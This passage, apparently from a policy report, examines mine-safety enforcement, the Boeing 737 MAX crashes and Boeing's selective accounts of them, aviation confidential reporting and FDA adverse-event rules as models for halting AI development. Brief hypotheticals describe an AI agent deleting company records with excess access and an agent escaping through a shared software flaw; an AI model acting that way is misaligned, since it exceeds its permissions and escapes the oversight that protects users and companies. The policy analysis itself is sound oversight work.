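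The investigators also found that staff on the surface warned miners underground when inspectors arrived, giving them time to fix or hide violations, and that the mine had twice as many accidents in 2009 as it reported. MSHA had an interest in blaming Massey because its own enforcement was under review, but a federal court convicted the mine's former head of security of lying to investigators about the advance warnings. The 65 percent fall in violations that inspectors found in late 2009 is weak evidence that the mine became safer if the miners knew the inspectors were coming.

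### The operators' reply

The industry answered that appeals are due process and put no miner at risk. Watzman (2010) made this argument to the House for the National Mining Association in *Testimony of Bruce Watzman*. An operator has to fix a cited hazard by the inspector's deadline even if it appeals, he said, and MSHA can close the area if it misses the deadline, so the hazard is fixed long before a judge hears the case. Watzman also blamed MSHA for the backlog. The agency had stopped holding most of the informal meetings where operators and officials used to settle disagreements, so operators who objected to a citation had to go to the commission.

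Watzman is right that contesting a citation did not delay the repair of the individual hazard. But Congress created the pattern rule for operators who fix each hazard and then let it return, and contests delayed the consequences of those repeat violations.

By Main's figures, inspectors' citations were seldom thrown out. MSHA and the commission threw out only 0.5 percent of citations and orders in 2009, or about 875. Some 20,000 contested citations became final that year, so operators got at most about 4 percent of them thrown out, assuming all 875 had been contested. Watzman said that MSHA was also reducing a "significant percent" of its enforcement actions in settlements, but gave no number.

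But in most contests, operators disputed how grave the violation was and how negligent they had been, not whether it had occurred. Gravity decides whether a violation is serious, and so whether it counts towards a pattern, so an operator could admit to a violation and still keep it out of the count by framing it narrowly before a judge. Sometimes the operator would have been right. Over half of MSHA's coal inspectors had joined since mid-2006, and Main accepted that inspectors needed better training to write citations that would be upheld.

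### The 2013 rule and the challenges to it

MSHA finally placed a mine in pattern status in 2011. In January 2013 it removed both conditions it had added in 1990, so from that March it could count every citation its inspectors had issued, even contested ones, and no longer had to send a warning first. Operators could instead check their own record each month on MSHA's website. An operator close to the threshold for pattern status could submit a plan to reduce its serious violations, and MSHA might hold off on imposing that status if the plan produced results.

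Operators objected that MSHA could now shut down parts of a mine over unproven allegations, without a hearing first. MSHA replied that the Supreme Court lets the government act before holding a hearing when public safety is at stake, as when a state suspends the license of a driver suspected of drunk driving. After receiving a withdrawal order, an operator could ask for urgent relief and get a hearing as early as four days later.

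MSHA issued the first notices under the new rule to three mining operations in October 2013, according to ISHN's *MSHA issues first POV notices under new rule* (2013). One was Brody Mining, which became the test case. Its notice listed 54 citations and orders, none of which was final. Brody asked for temporary relief on 4 November, but a judge refused on 21 November because the company had not shown that its miners would be just as safe if relief were granted. Brody also contested the withdrawal orders, which stayed in force in the meantime.

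The review commission upheld the rule in August 2014, reasoning that the Act does not say whether "violations" means proven ones and that Congress had left the criteria to the Secretary of Labor (Jordan, Young and colleagues, *Secretary of Labor v. Brody Mining, LLC*, 2014). The same month, a federal appeals court dismissed the industry's direct challenge for lack of jurisdiction (Moore, *National Mining Association, et al v. MSHA, et al*). In November a judge dismissed the notice against Brody, and the commission agreed to review that decision (Young, Cohen and Nakamura, *Secretary of Labor v. Brody Mining, LLC*). In December coal associations filed a new suit in a lower court (Ohio Coal Association, *Coal Association Complaint POV Rule*, 2014).

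MSHA forecast that the rule would prevent about 1,800 injuries over ten years, but that figure assumes that each mine with an improvement plan would avoid one injury a year. The number of contests would not reliably measure the rule's effect either, because the backlog had fallen from about 82,000 violations in February 2010 to 59,000 by January 2013, before the rule took effect, and operators still had fines to contest.

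### Final findings or allegations

Requiring final findings before a halt gives operators a reason to delay, but acting on allegations alone will sometimes halt an operator that did nothing wrong. For coal mines, acting on allegations seems clearly better, partly because a mistaken halt there does fairly little harm. A withdrawal order usually covers only the area near the hazard, and operators fix most serious violations within hours. A halt on training a frontier model might last weeks and cover the whole project. If it rested on an allegation, the developer would need a hearing within days, and it would be better for the regulator to stop only the activity that caused the incident.

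A trigger based on a pattern also tolerates mistaken citations better than one based on a single event. Suppose a mine needs 20 serious citations to qualify, and inspectors wrongly mark one violation in ten as serious. A mine with 40 citations would still have about 36 valid ones, so it would qualify anyway. But a mine with 21 would fall below the threshold nearly two times in three once the errors were corrected. If one incident is enough to trigger a halt, as in most AI proposals, the same error rate would make one halt in ten a mistake.

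MSHA could act on allegations because its own inspectors had made them. It declined to adopt a scoring model that relied heavily on accidents reported by operators, though its criteria include working days lost to injury. Some commenters warned that counting injuries at all would lead operators to stop reporting them. Others pointed out that large unionized mines, where miners are encouraged to show inspectors every violation, would look worse than mines where nobody speaks up. An AI regulator without inspectors inside the laboratories would depend much more on what developers report. The regulator could stop developers from gaining time through appeals, as MSHA did with mine operators in 2013, but developers would then have more reason to keep incidents out of the record.

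## Boeing 737 MAX: how the first crash was explained before the grounding

Until 2013, MSHA had to wait for an appeal to end before it could count a contested violation towards a pattern. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft, could by contrast have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX at any time after one crashed in October 2018. Within weeks, the FAA had concluded that some of Boeing's software needed to be redesigned, but the MAX kept flying until a second one crashed in much the same way, less than five months after the first. Between the crashes, Boeing mostly cited maintenance and pilot procedure when it publicly explained the first.

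Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board.

### What the software did and what pilots knew

Boeing designed the MAX to compete with a rival's more fuel-efficient aircraft. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s, and their size and position made the nose pitch up in a sharp, high-speed turn. Airline pilots would not normally fly such a turn, but the FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft because of this tendency. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

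MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor measured a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off, as happened in both crashes. If the pilots brought the nose back up, MCAS could push it down again, and keep doing so for as long as the reading stayed wrong.

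Boeing first designed MCAS to work only at high speed, between about Mach 0.6 and 0.8. Boeing later extended the range down to Mach 0.2, covering nearly all of normal flight, including the minutes around takeoff and landing. Boeing accepted these facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021).

Neither the pilots' manuals nor the training for pilots moving from older 737s mentioned MCAS. Boeing wanted the FAA to require only "Level B" training, which a pilot could finish on a tablet in a few hours. "Level D" training would have meant sessions in a full-flight simulator, and Boeing put the cost at $243.6 million. The Lion Air pilots did not know that the aircraft had software that could push the nose down without their input (Fortune, 2024).

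### Boeing's account of the Lion Air crash

On 6 November 2018 Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about faulty angle-of-attack readings. The bulletin pointed them to existing guidance, according to Boeing's summary in World Airline News' *Boeing statement on MAX 8 Operations Manual Bulletin* (2018). This was the checklist for a "runaway stabilizer", in which pilots cut power to the stabilizer's motor and adjust the stabilizer by hand. A day later the FAA ordered airlines to add the bulletin's instructions to their flight manuals. Neither document named MCAS, and critics later faulted both Boeing and the FAA for the omission, as Flying notes.

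The advice was correct in that following the checklist disables MCAS. Another crew had used it on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash and landed safely. But the bulletin presented a new hazard as one pilots already knew. Pilots learned how to respond to unwanted stabilizer movement, but not that new software could cause it repeatedly because of a single bad sensor.

Boeing's internal assessment was less reassuring. Cooley PubCo (2022) summarizes the later findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. In November, Boeing's Safety Review Board decided that repeated MCAS activation was an "airplane safety issue" that required a fix, because pilots might have too little time to respond before losing the aircraft. Boeing's engineers concluded in mid-November that MCAS needed a redesign but that the fleet could keep flying in the meantime.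 Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, learned of the board's conclusions at about the same time.

Boeing was then drafting a press release. The company's shares had fallen more than 11 percent, and Muilenburg complained in an email about "playing defense". Some drafts mentioned the redesign, but the final version left it out. According to Cooley PubCo's summary, Muilenburg suggested the cut, while ISS Governance attributes the suggestion to the communications team.

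Boeing published the statement on 27 November, after Indonesian investigators released their preliminary report. World Airline News' *Boeing statement on Lion Air flight 610 preliminary report* (2018) reproduces it in full. Boeing reviewed the aircraft's maintenance over the preceding days and noted that the Indonesian report has no records of how the airline installed or calibrated a replacement sensor. It described how the previous crew used the checklist, but noted that the report does not state whether the crew of Flight 610 did. Boeing referred three times to "automatic nose down trim" without naming the software responsible, and assured passengers that the MAX is "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies".

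Apart from that assurance, the statement was mostly an accurate selection from the Indonesian report, which makes it a clear example of narrow framing. A senior official at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, complained to Boeing that the statement was "not appropriate" and that its choice of facts led readers to Boeing's conclusions. Boeing's shares rose 4.8 percent.

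In Boeing's defense, it had shown drafts of the statement to the FAA and the NTSB, and the complaint came only after publication. MCAS was also no longer secret. FlightGlobal called the detailed response unusual for a manufacturer and noted that Boeing had already indicated that the checklist would disengage MCAS. The SEC (2022) fined Boeing $200 million over this statement and later ones, but it charged negligence rather than deliberate fraud, and Boeing neither admitted nor denied the findings.

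The statement cannot explain why the FAA let the MAX keep flying, because the FAA already knew about the redesign. If the statement helped prevent a halt, it did so by reassuring people who knew less and might have demanded one, such as passengers, airlines and perhaps foreign regulators.

### The FAA's risk estimate

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the MAX would have about 15 fatal accidents over its service life if Boeing left MCAS unchanged. FlightGlobal reported the estimate a year later, when a House committee released the FAA document. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) adds that the FAA concluded that 99 crews in 100 could follow its November directive and react within ten seconds.

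The FAA agreed with Boeing that the fleet could fly while engineers worked on the software, but wanted the redesign much sooner than Boeing had planned. A rough calculation helps explain the decision. If the fleet eventually numbered 4,800 aircraft, each flying for 30 years, it would fly 144,000 aircraft-years in all, and fifteen accidents would mean one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. If a fix took six months, about 350 aircraft would fly 175 aircraft-years in that time, so the chance of another crash before the fix would be about 2 percent.

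The estimate depends almost entirely on how pilots respond. If it assumed that one crew in 100 would fail, it implied about 1,500 dangerous activations over the life of the fleet. If one crew in ten failed, those activations would cause about 150 fatal accidents, and the chance of a crash within six months would rise to about 17 percent. The only real evidence came from the two Lion Air flights, and one of those crews had failed. Neither crew had seen the directive, so the flights did not disprove the assumed 99 percent success rate, but they gave it little support. The prediction of one crash in 9,600 aircraft-years should also have looked doubtful, because a MAX had already crashed within 17 months of the model entering service.

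The same numbers show why a manufacturer would resist an early grounding. Let H₁ be the cost of grounding the fleet now, H₂ the cost of a grounding after a second crash, and r the chance of that crash before the fix is ready. If the company considers only its own money, it prefers to keep flying when

rH₂ < H₁

If r is 2 percent, a later grounding would have to cost 50 times as much as an immediate one to change the company's mind, but only about six times as much if r is 17 percent. The company can therefore avoid the halt without hiding anything, provided the regulator agrees with its estimate of r. It also has most of the engineering data needed to make that estimate. The formula leaves out the passengers, who bear most of the risk. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said Boeing and the FAA had "both gambled with public safety" between the crashes, according to ASIS International.

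### How the grounding came about

Other countries acted against the MAX before the FAA did. China grounded its fleet on 11 March 2019, a day after the second crash, in Ethiopia. On 12 March, the European Union, Britain, Australia and Singapore closed their airspace to the model or suspended its flights. They all acted before anyone had read the flight recorders, because two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after takeoff. The FAA said on the evening of 12 March that it had found no systemic problem and had no basis for a grounding.

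Canada's transport minister grounded the MAX the next day, saying that new satellite data showed the Ethiopian flight's climbs and descents resembled Lion Air's. The data came from Aireon, a company that tracks aircraft by satellite. Within hours, the FAA changed its position and grounded the MAX too, citing refined satellite data and physical evidence from the crash site. Boeing also recommended the suspension, but said it still had full confidence in the aircraft.

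Boeing and the FAA did not control the tracking data and could not stop foreign regulators from acting. Those regulators also had less to lose by grounding the MAX, since they had not certified it and most had no manufacturer of their own to protect. If an AI model misbehaved only on its developer's servers, there would be no comparable record outside the developer's control.

The grounding in the United States lasted just over 20 months, from 13 March 2019 to 18 November 2020. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) put Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars. By January 2020, Boeing itself estimated the costs at more than $18 billion, including compensation for airlines and slower production. A grounding in November 2018 would probably have cost less, since Boeing was already working on the fix and would have had to answer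 for only one crash. But it might still have been long, because regulators examining the aircraft closely could have found other problems, as they did in 2019 and 2020.

### Several causes, and one in common

Indonesia's final report, published in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors. Several concerned Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, its reliance on one sensor, and its lack of guidance on MCAS. Others were that an American repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, the airline had not properly recorded the faults on the previous flight, and the crew had struggled to run checklists and work together amid many alarms. Boeing's November 2018 statement had been right that maintenance and the pilots' response mattered.

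The Ethiopian crash led to more disagreement. The preliminary report found that faulty data from one sensor had triggered MCAS. According to a summary by the U.S. House of Representatives (2019), the report also found that the pilots, who knew about MCAS after the Lion Air crash, had cut off power to the stabilizer as the emergency checklist required. But they could not turn the stabilizer far enough by hand, and when they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

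In their final report, in December 2022, Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS and said little about the crew. The NTSB, which takes part in foreign investigations of American-built aircraft, objected. It agreed that MCAS was a cause, but said that the crew had left the engines at high thrust, which made the stabilizer harder to move by hand, and that they could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. French investigators also wanted more on the crew's performance. Ethiopia attributed the sensor's failure to an electrical fault, while the NTSB attributed it to an impact, most likely with a bird.

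| | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the bad reading | Miscalibrated sensor | Disputed (electrical fault or bird strike) |
| Did the pilots know about MCAS? | No | Yes |
| Did they cut the stabilizer's power? | No | Yes, but later restored it |
| Did MCAS repeatedly push the nose down? | Yes | Yes |

The NTSB was right to want the crew's part investigated, because airlines can't improve training if an accident report leaves out what the pilots did. An American agency may have had some interest in spreading the blame for an American aircraft, but the NTSB had criticized Boeing's press release in 2018 for emphasizing causes other than the aircraft. Ryan (2026) notes in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* that the NTSB had also questioned, in its recommendations on certification, how manufacturers predict pilots' reactions to several alerts at once. If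 a design works only when pilots react quickly and correctly under those conditions, a pilot's mistake is partly caused by the design.

Other sources summarize the same evidence differently. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blames Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's lack of transparency and poor FAA oversight. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS. A company disputing the cause of an incident can find some support in almost any of these accounts.

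A long list of true causes helps a company avoid a halt because the causes outside the company are usually cheaper to fix. If maintenance was at fault, the airline can improve it. If the pilots missed a procedure, the manufacturer can remind them of it, as Boeing did in November 2018. Each remedy is reasonable, and together they can make a halt seem excessive even though the aircraft still has the defect.

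A regulator deciding on a halt needs to know whether the product could contribute to the same harm again before the company fixes it, not how much of the blame belongs to the product. Boeing's Safety Review Board had effectively concluded in November 2018 that the 737 MAX could. MCAS was dangerous in both crashes, although they involved different airlines, different sensor faults and pilots with different knowledge.

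The distinction matters for the wording of an AI halt rule. Suppose an employee gives an AI agent more access than it needs, and the agent deletes the company's records. The developer can truthfully point to the employee's mistake, but other customers will make the same one. A rule that covers only incidents "caused by" the model would invite months of argument over the employee's share of the blame. Covering every incident to which a model contributed would be too broad, because a model contributes in some sense to almost everything that goes wrong while people are using it. A better rule would require a halt only when the model contributed to the incident and a similar one could realistically happen again.

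### The criminal case

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. The charge concerned what two of Boeing's technical pilots had concealed from the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the part of the FAA that decides how much training pilots need. It did not concern the November press release or accuse Boeing of hiding MCAS from the whole FAA.

In 2015 Boeing told the FAA group that set pilot training that MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, could act only in sharp, high-speed turns. In November 2016 a Boeing pilot discovered in a simulator that it also acted at low speed, and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Neither pilot corrected the mistake. In the following months, the first pilot twice asked the group to delete MCAS from its report on the aircraft, saying that the software operated outside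 normal flight. The group agreed, and so the manuals left MCAS out. Boeing had told the FAA staff who judge airworthiness about the wider speed range, but it had not told the group.

Some of the deception came after the Lion Air crash, while the group was evaluating changes to MCAS for pilot training purposes. The second pilot told the group that he had not previously known about the wider range, and he caused Boeing to give the group a misleading presentation about why MCAS was missing from the report.

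Boeing admitted these facts in exchange for deferred prosecution. It agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion to compensate airlines for the grounding and $500 million for the victims' families. The criminal penalty was only $243.6 million, exactly what Boeing had expected to save by avoiding simulator training. A penalty that only cancels the expected saving deters a company only if it is certain to be caught. Boeing received no credit for voluntary disclosure because it had not come forward, and prosecutors said it had frustrated their investigation for the first six months. They still set the penalty at the bottom of the range, which went up to $487.2 million.

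A jury acquitted Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, of all charges in March 2022, according to an update to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. That October, a judge in Boeing's case ruled that the conspiracy had directly harmed the families of those killed in the crashes. According to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the department found in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to run a proper anti-fraud program, Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, and the court rejected the deal in December.

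In May 2025, under a new administration, the department agreed not to prosecute. Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025). Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, saying that he had no authority to refuse, although the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit ruled against them on 31 March 2026 and declined in May to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). In September, a lawyer for some of the families announced that a $444.5 million fund, which Boeing set up under the 2025 agreement, was starting to make payments. The fund amounts to about $1.28 million for each person killed.

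## Aviation's confidential reporting system

Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled FAA staff about MCAS. Yet every month thousands of people in American aviation voluntarily write to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) about their own mistakes and the hazards they have seen. The FAA funds the system and NASA runs it. At least one proposal for reporting AI near misses copies it closely.

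### A warning that reached one airline

On 1 December 1974, controllers cleared TWA Flight 514 for its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, while it was 44 miles out. The crew took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet immediately. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach at night and narrowly missed the mountain. They realized what had happened only after landing. The crew reported the mistake through United's new internal reporting program, and United warned its own pilots. But airlines had no way to share such warnings with each other, as NASA's *ASRS* recounts. The NTSB found that the FAA had known for several years that people misunderstood the wording of air traffic clearances, and had not fixed it in time to prevent the crash.

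The NTSB recommended a national reporting system, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), and the FAA set one up in April 1975. The FAA promised not to discipline most people who reported promptly. Pilots and others were still wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, writes Reynard, a director of the ASRS, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. So the FAA asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone in aviation, to receive the reports instead. NASA began doing so on 15 April 1976.

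### What happens to a report

Anyone can file a report, on paper or online, using a form with a strip that identifies the reporter. Under the current rules, set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's name attached. Neither kind of report gets any of the system's protections.

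With any other report, an analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then date-stamps the identification strip and returns it to the reporter as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Analysts also delete the names of other people, companies and aircraft. If the hazard is urgent, NASA sends an alert without names to the FAA and others who can fix it. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

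The reporter gets two kinds of protection. The FAA promises not to use the report against anyone, which Reynard calls "use immunity". It also waives the penalty if it learns of the violation from another source, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
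- the person can prove that they filed a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can still record the violation, but it won't fine the person or suspend their license. Air traffic controllers have a separate program with its own terms.

The waiver works like free insurance for a pilot who has broken a rule by accident. Let S be the pilot's loss from a suspension, and p the chance that the FAA hears of the violation from someone else. A pilot who stays silent has an expected loss of pS. Reporting removes that loss if the waiver applies, and it does not raise p, because NASA gives the FAA no names. The pilot is therefore better off reporting, however small p is. A developer that reports an incident under a halt rule does raise the chance of discovery, because it tells the regulator about something that might never have come out.

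The FAA narrowed the original, more lenient waiver in July 1979, after an argument over whether reporters needed a waiver at all. Reynard thinks the original version would eventually have ended the program, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules. In his view, a reporting system needs use immunity to succeed, though it might succeed without waiving penalties.

### How much the protection achieved

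People do use the system. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, counted 1,464 reports in the first three months. By 1997 NASA was receiving about 32,000 a year. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots.

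This growth does not show how much the protection matters, because reporters have always had some form of it. Filing also became easier, and airlines can now forward copies of reports from their own systems. Reporting kept growing over the long run after the FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979, so a very generous waiver was probably not essential, though this is weak evidence.

The first quarter's figures are more direct evidence of trust. About 99 percent of reporters gave their names, although they could have reported anonymously. At the time, NASA kept a temporary file of the dates and places of incidents so that the FAA could check whether a waiver might apply. The FAA asked about 169 cases, but NASA had a report for only 16. Billings and colleagues concluded that the waiver had at most a small effect on enforcement. The figures also suggest that many violations went unreported, though the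 system was new and some pilots may not have known about it.

The reports led to repairs. NASA sent out 130 alerts in the first quarter and had received 108 replies by mid-August. In 51 of those cases, the FAA or another recipient had fixed the problem or said it would, and in another 19 the work was already under way. Some alerts concerned the kind of confusion that had caused the fatal crash of Flight 514, in which pilots and controllers disagreed about whether an earlier altitude restriction still applied after a new clearance. The FAA issued notices to controllers about it.

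It is harder to show whether the system has made flying safer overall. NASA credits it with contributing to several reforms, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical stages of flight. But the reforms had other supporters, and NASA accepts that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

The number of reports can fall for good or bad reasons, so it cannot settle the question. In a program for air charter companies, monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that flying may have become safer, winter weather may have raised the January figure, or fewer people may have taken part.

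### Airlines, unions and the FAA in one room

Many airlines run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees submit safety reports to a committee of company, union and FAA representatives. The committee decides whether to accept each report, looks for the cause and agrees on what to fix. Nobody can use an accepted report as grounds for discipline. The committee rejects late reports and those that appear to involve gross negligence, crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Air traffic controllers have a similar program, and the FAA can match a pilot's account with a controller's account of the same event.

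Unlike NASA, these committees know which company is involved and can change how it works. But NASA has warned that worries about liability can distort what people say inside a company, and that companies may be tempted to suppress information that makes them look bad. If an airline does not share its reports, other airlines cannot learn from them, as happened with United in 1974.

### The data before the 2025 collision

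On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was on a charted path called Route 4. A helicopter flying at the route's maximum altitude over the Potomac's eastern shore would pass about 75 feet below a jet landing on one of the runways.

Pilots and controllers had reported close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport for years. Radar had recorded far more. The NTSB's final report gives these figures:

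| Source | Period | Close encounters | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' ASAP reports | 2020–2024 | 85 | 18 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 2011–2023 | 26 | 2 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 2013–2024 | 90 | 8 |
| ASRS public database | 1988–2024 | 33 | 1 |
| Radar: under 1 nautical mile apart and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 4,681 |
| Radar: under 1,500 feet apart and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 85 | 26 |

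The count of 15,214 encounters came from radar, according to the final report, although Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said in March 2025 that it came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used "any time", as FlightGlobal reported. Most of these encounters were not near misses, because two aircraft almost a nautical mile apart may be in no danger, and the data do not show whether the pilots could see each other. The encounters in the last row were much closer, and there were about as many of them each year as there were reports. People may therefore have been reporting a good share of the worst encounters, but the two sets of data cannot confirm this.

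The FAA already had access to all of this data and missed the danger. Its software flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. According to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), FAA reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, partly because they mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. Controllers at the airport had also proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4 after a near miss in 2013, but the FAA did not act. The NTSB included the failures to review data and act on recommendations in the collision's probable cause.

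One of the FAA's reassuring measures left out the part of the approach to Reagan National where helicopters and jets came closest. It counted how often the collision-avoidance system on airliners issued instructions to climb or descend. The rate near Reagan National was 13.9 per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the system issues no such instructions below 900 feet during a descent, and the helicopter and jet in this accident collided at about 278 feet.

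Voluntary reporting misses events that the people involved do not notice. The Army had no near-miss reports from the area, although 13 months of radar data showed that about half of the helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 exceeded the altitude limit at least once. The Army did not collect flight data that would have revealed this, and helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off an alarm in another aircraft.

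Fear was also part of the problem, though apparently not the main part. Controllers at the airport said they were comfortable using their confidential program, but some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues. One specialist would speak to investigators only after retiring. She said people had failed to report events as the rules required.

Confidentiality also made the investigation harder. The NTSB got only summaries of the pilots' and controllers' voluntary reports, under an agreement that lets the data-sharing program's own board approve or refuse the NTSB's requests.

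### What an AI company could copy

An engineer who accidentally leaves a test environment connected to the internet, like a pilot who descends too early, knows exactly what went wrong and has a personal reason to keep quiet. In 2023, Shrishak proposed a near-miss reporting system for AI that closely follows the ASRS, in a passage quoted by Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues. Reporting would be voluntary and confidential, reporters would get a receipt and limited immunity from fines, and a trusted third party, rather than a regulator, would run the database.

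The receipt and the third party would transfer easily to AI. The immunity would be worth less to AI engineers, who have no government license to lose and mostly fear punishment by their employer, which no outside body could waive. The airline committees are a better model because the company agrees in advance not to punish people for what they report. Staff would also need legal protection from retaliation in case the company broke its promise. Someone, perhaps elected staff representatives, would have to take the union's place on the committee.

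Anonymity would also be harder to preserve in AI. U.S. airlines employ so many pilots that a report without names could have come from any of thousands of people. There are only a few frontier developers, and perhaps twenty people at one of them know about a given incident. Colleagues could often identify the writer from the technical details, and rivals could identify the company. Removing those details would protect the reporter but might leave little to learn from.

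Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, warn against relying on voluntary reporting alone, because in healthcare it missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. They recommend combining it with mandatory reporting and reports from the public, and suggest collecting some data automatically. The Washington collision supports automatic collection, as long as someone is responsible for analyzing the data. Logs of AI agents' actions could serve the same purpose as radar data, but the developer usually holds them.

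None of this would shield a company from a halt. The ASRS does not shield airlines or manufacturers either, because it waives penalties only for individuals. If reports reveal a dangerous fault in a type of aircraft, NASA can alert the FAA, which can still ground that type. According to an older FAA circular, the agency sends companies that disclose their own violations a letter of correction instead of a fine, but this does not protect them from a grounding. The ASRS also excludes accidents, and their AI equivalent, incidents that cause serious harm, would be among the most likely to trigger a halt.

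A confidential system would also do little to deter a company from hiding an incident. If the third party removes the company's name from an employee's report, the regulator is no more likely to discover what the company did. If the third party passes the name on, the report could halt the employee's own project, so fewer employees would report incidents.

A system like the ASRS could still spread warnings. If an agent at one company escapes through a flaw in software that other developers also use, an alert can describe the flaw without naming the company, so the others can fix it. TWA's pilots needed such a warning in 1974. But if the fault is in one company's model, a regulator has to know which model to stop.

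## Drug trials and drug sales: disputes over whether the product did the harm

Investigators had wreckage and flight recorders from both 737 MAX crashes and still disagreed about the crew's share of the blame. Drug companies have more room to argue, because their customers are already ill and most of the harms a drug might do also happen to people who never took it. American regulators have dealt with this uncertainty for decades and have found ways to stop a product without first establishing what happened to each patient.

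### What a company has to report, and how fast

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the term adverse event for any harmful medical event after taking a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. A company that runs a drug trial, known as the sponsor, does not have to report every adverse event quickly. According to eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the online text of the federal regulation, a single event needs a fast report if it meets three conditions:

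- It is serious, which covers death, immediate danger of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects.
- It is unexpected, meaning that the safety brochure for the trial's doctors does not list it, or lists only a milder form.
- There is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it, meaning that some evidence suggests a causal link.

The sponsor has 15 calendar days to tell the FDA, or seven if the event was fatal or life-threatening. The seven days run from when the sponsor first receives the information, but the 15 days run from when it decides that the event qualifies for reporting. A sponsor that takes two months to decide whether a hospital admission qualifies has therefore not missed the 15-day deadline, although the regulation also requires it to review safety information promptly.

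How much evidence the sponsor needs before reporting an event depends on the event. One case is enough if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs, as liver injury is. One or more cases can be enough for an event without that association, such as a torn tendon, if it is rare among the patients in the trial. If the patients' disease often causes the event, the sponsor has to compare treated patients with a control group, and reports the event if it is more frequent among the treated patients.

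This leaves the sponsor judging its own product. Doctors in a trial must immediately tell the sponsor about every serious adverse event, related to the drug or not, and give a view on the cause, according to a summary of the FDA's December 2025 guidance by WCG, a clinical trial services company. The sponsor then decides which events go to the FDA within the deadline. If it attributes a death to the underlying disease, it doesn't have to file a fast report. Once the investigator's brochure lists liver failure, another case of the same kind no longer counts as unexpected, and the sponsor has to report quickly only if such cases become noticeably more common than the brochure indicates.

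The rule is stricter once a drug is on sale. eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires the company to report a serious and unexpected event within 15 days of first hearing of it, whether or not the company thinks the drug was the cause. The one exception is for events in a study of the approved drug, which the company must report within 15 days only if it concludes that the drug may have been responsible.

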